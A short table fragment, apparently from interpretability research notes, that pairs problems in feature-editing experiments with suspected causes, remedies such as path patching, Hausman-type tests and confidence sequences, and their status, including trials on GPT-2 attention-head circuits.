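| No coefficient, and only very large shifts have an effect | The edit leaves the normal range | Repeat with shifts of ordinary size | Tried for effects on answers |
| An upstream shift implies a larger effect than a direct edit | Influence that bypasses the feature | Upstream shift combined with path patching | Proposal |
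| Moderate difference, few sentences | Sampling error | Hausman-type test on the same new sentences | Proposal |
| The verdict changes as more runs arrive | Repeated looks at the results | Confidence sequence | Tried on GPT-2 circuits of attention heads |
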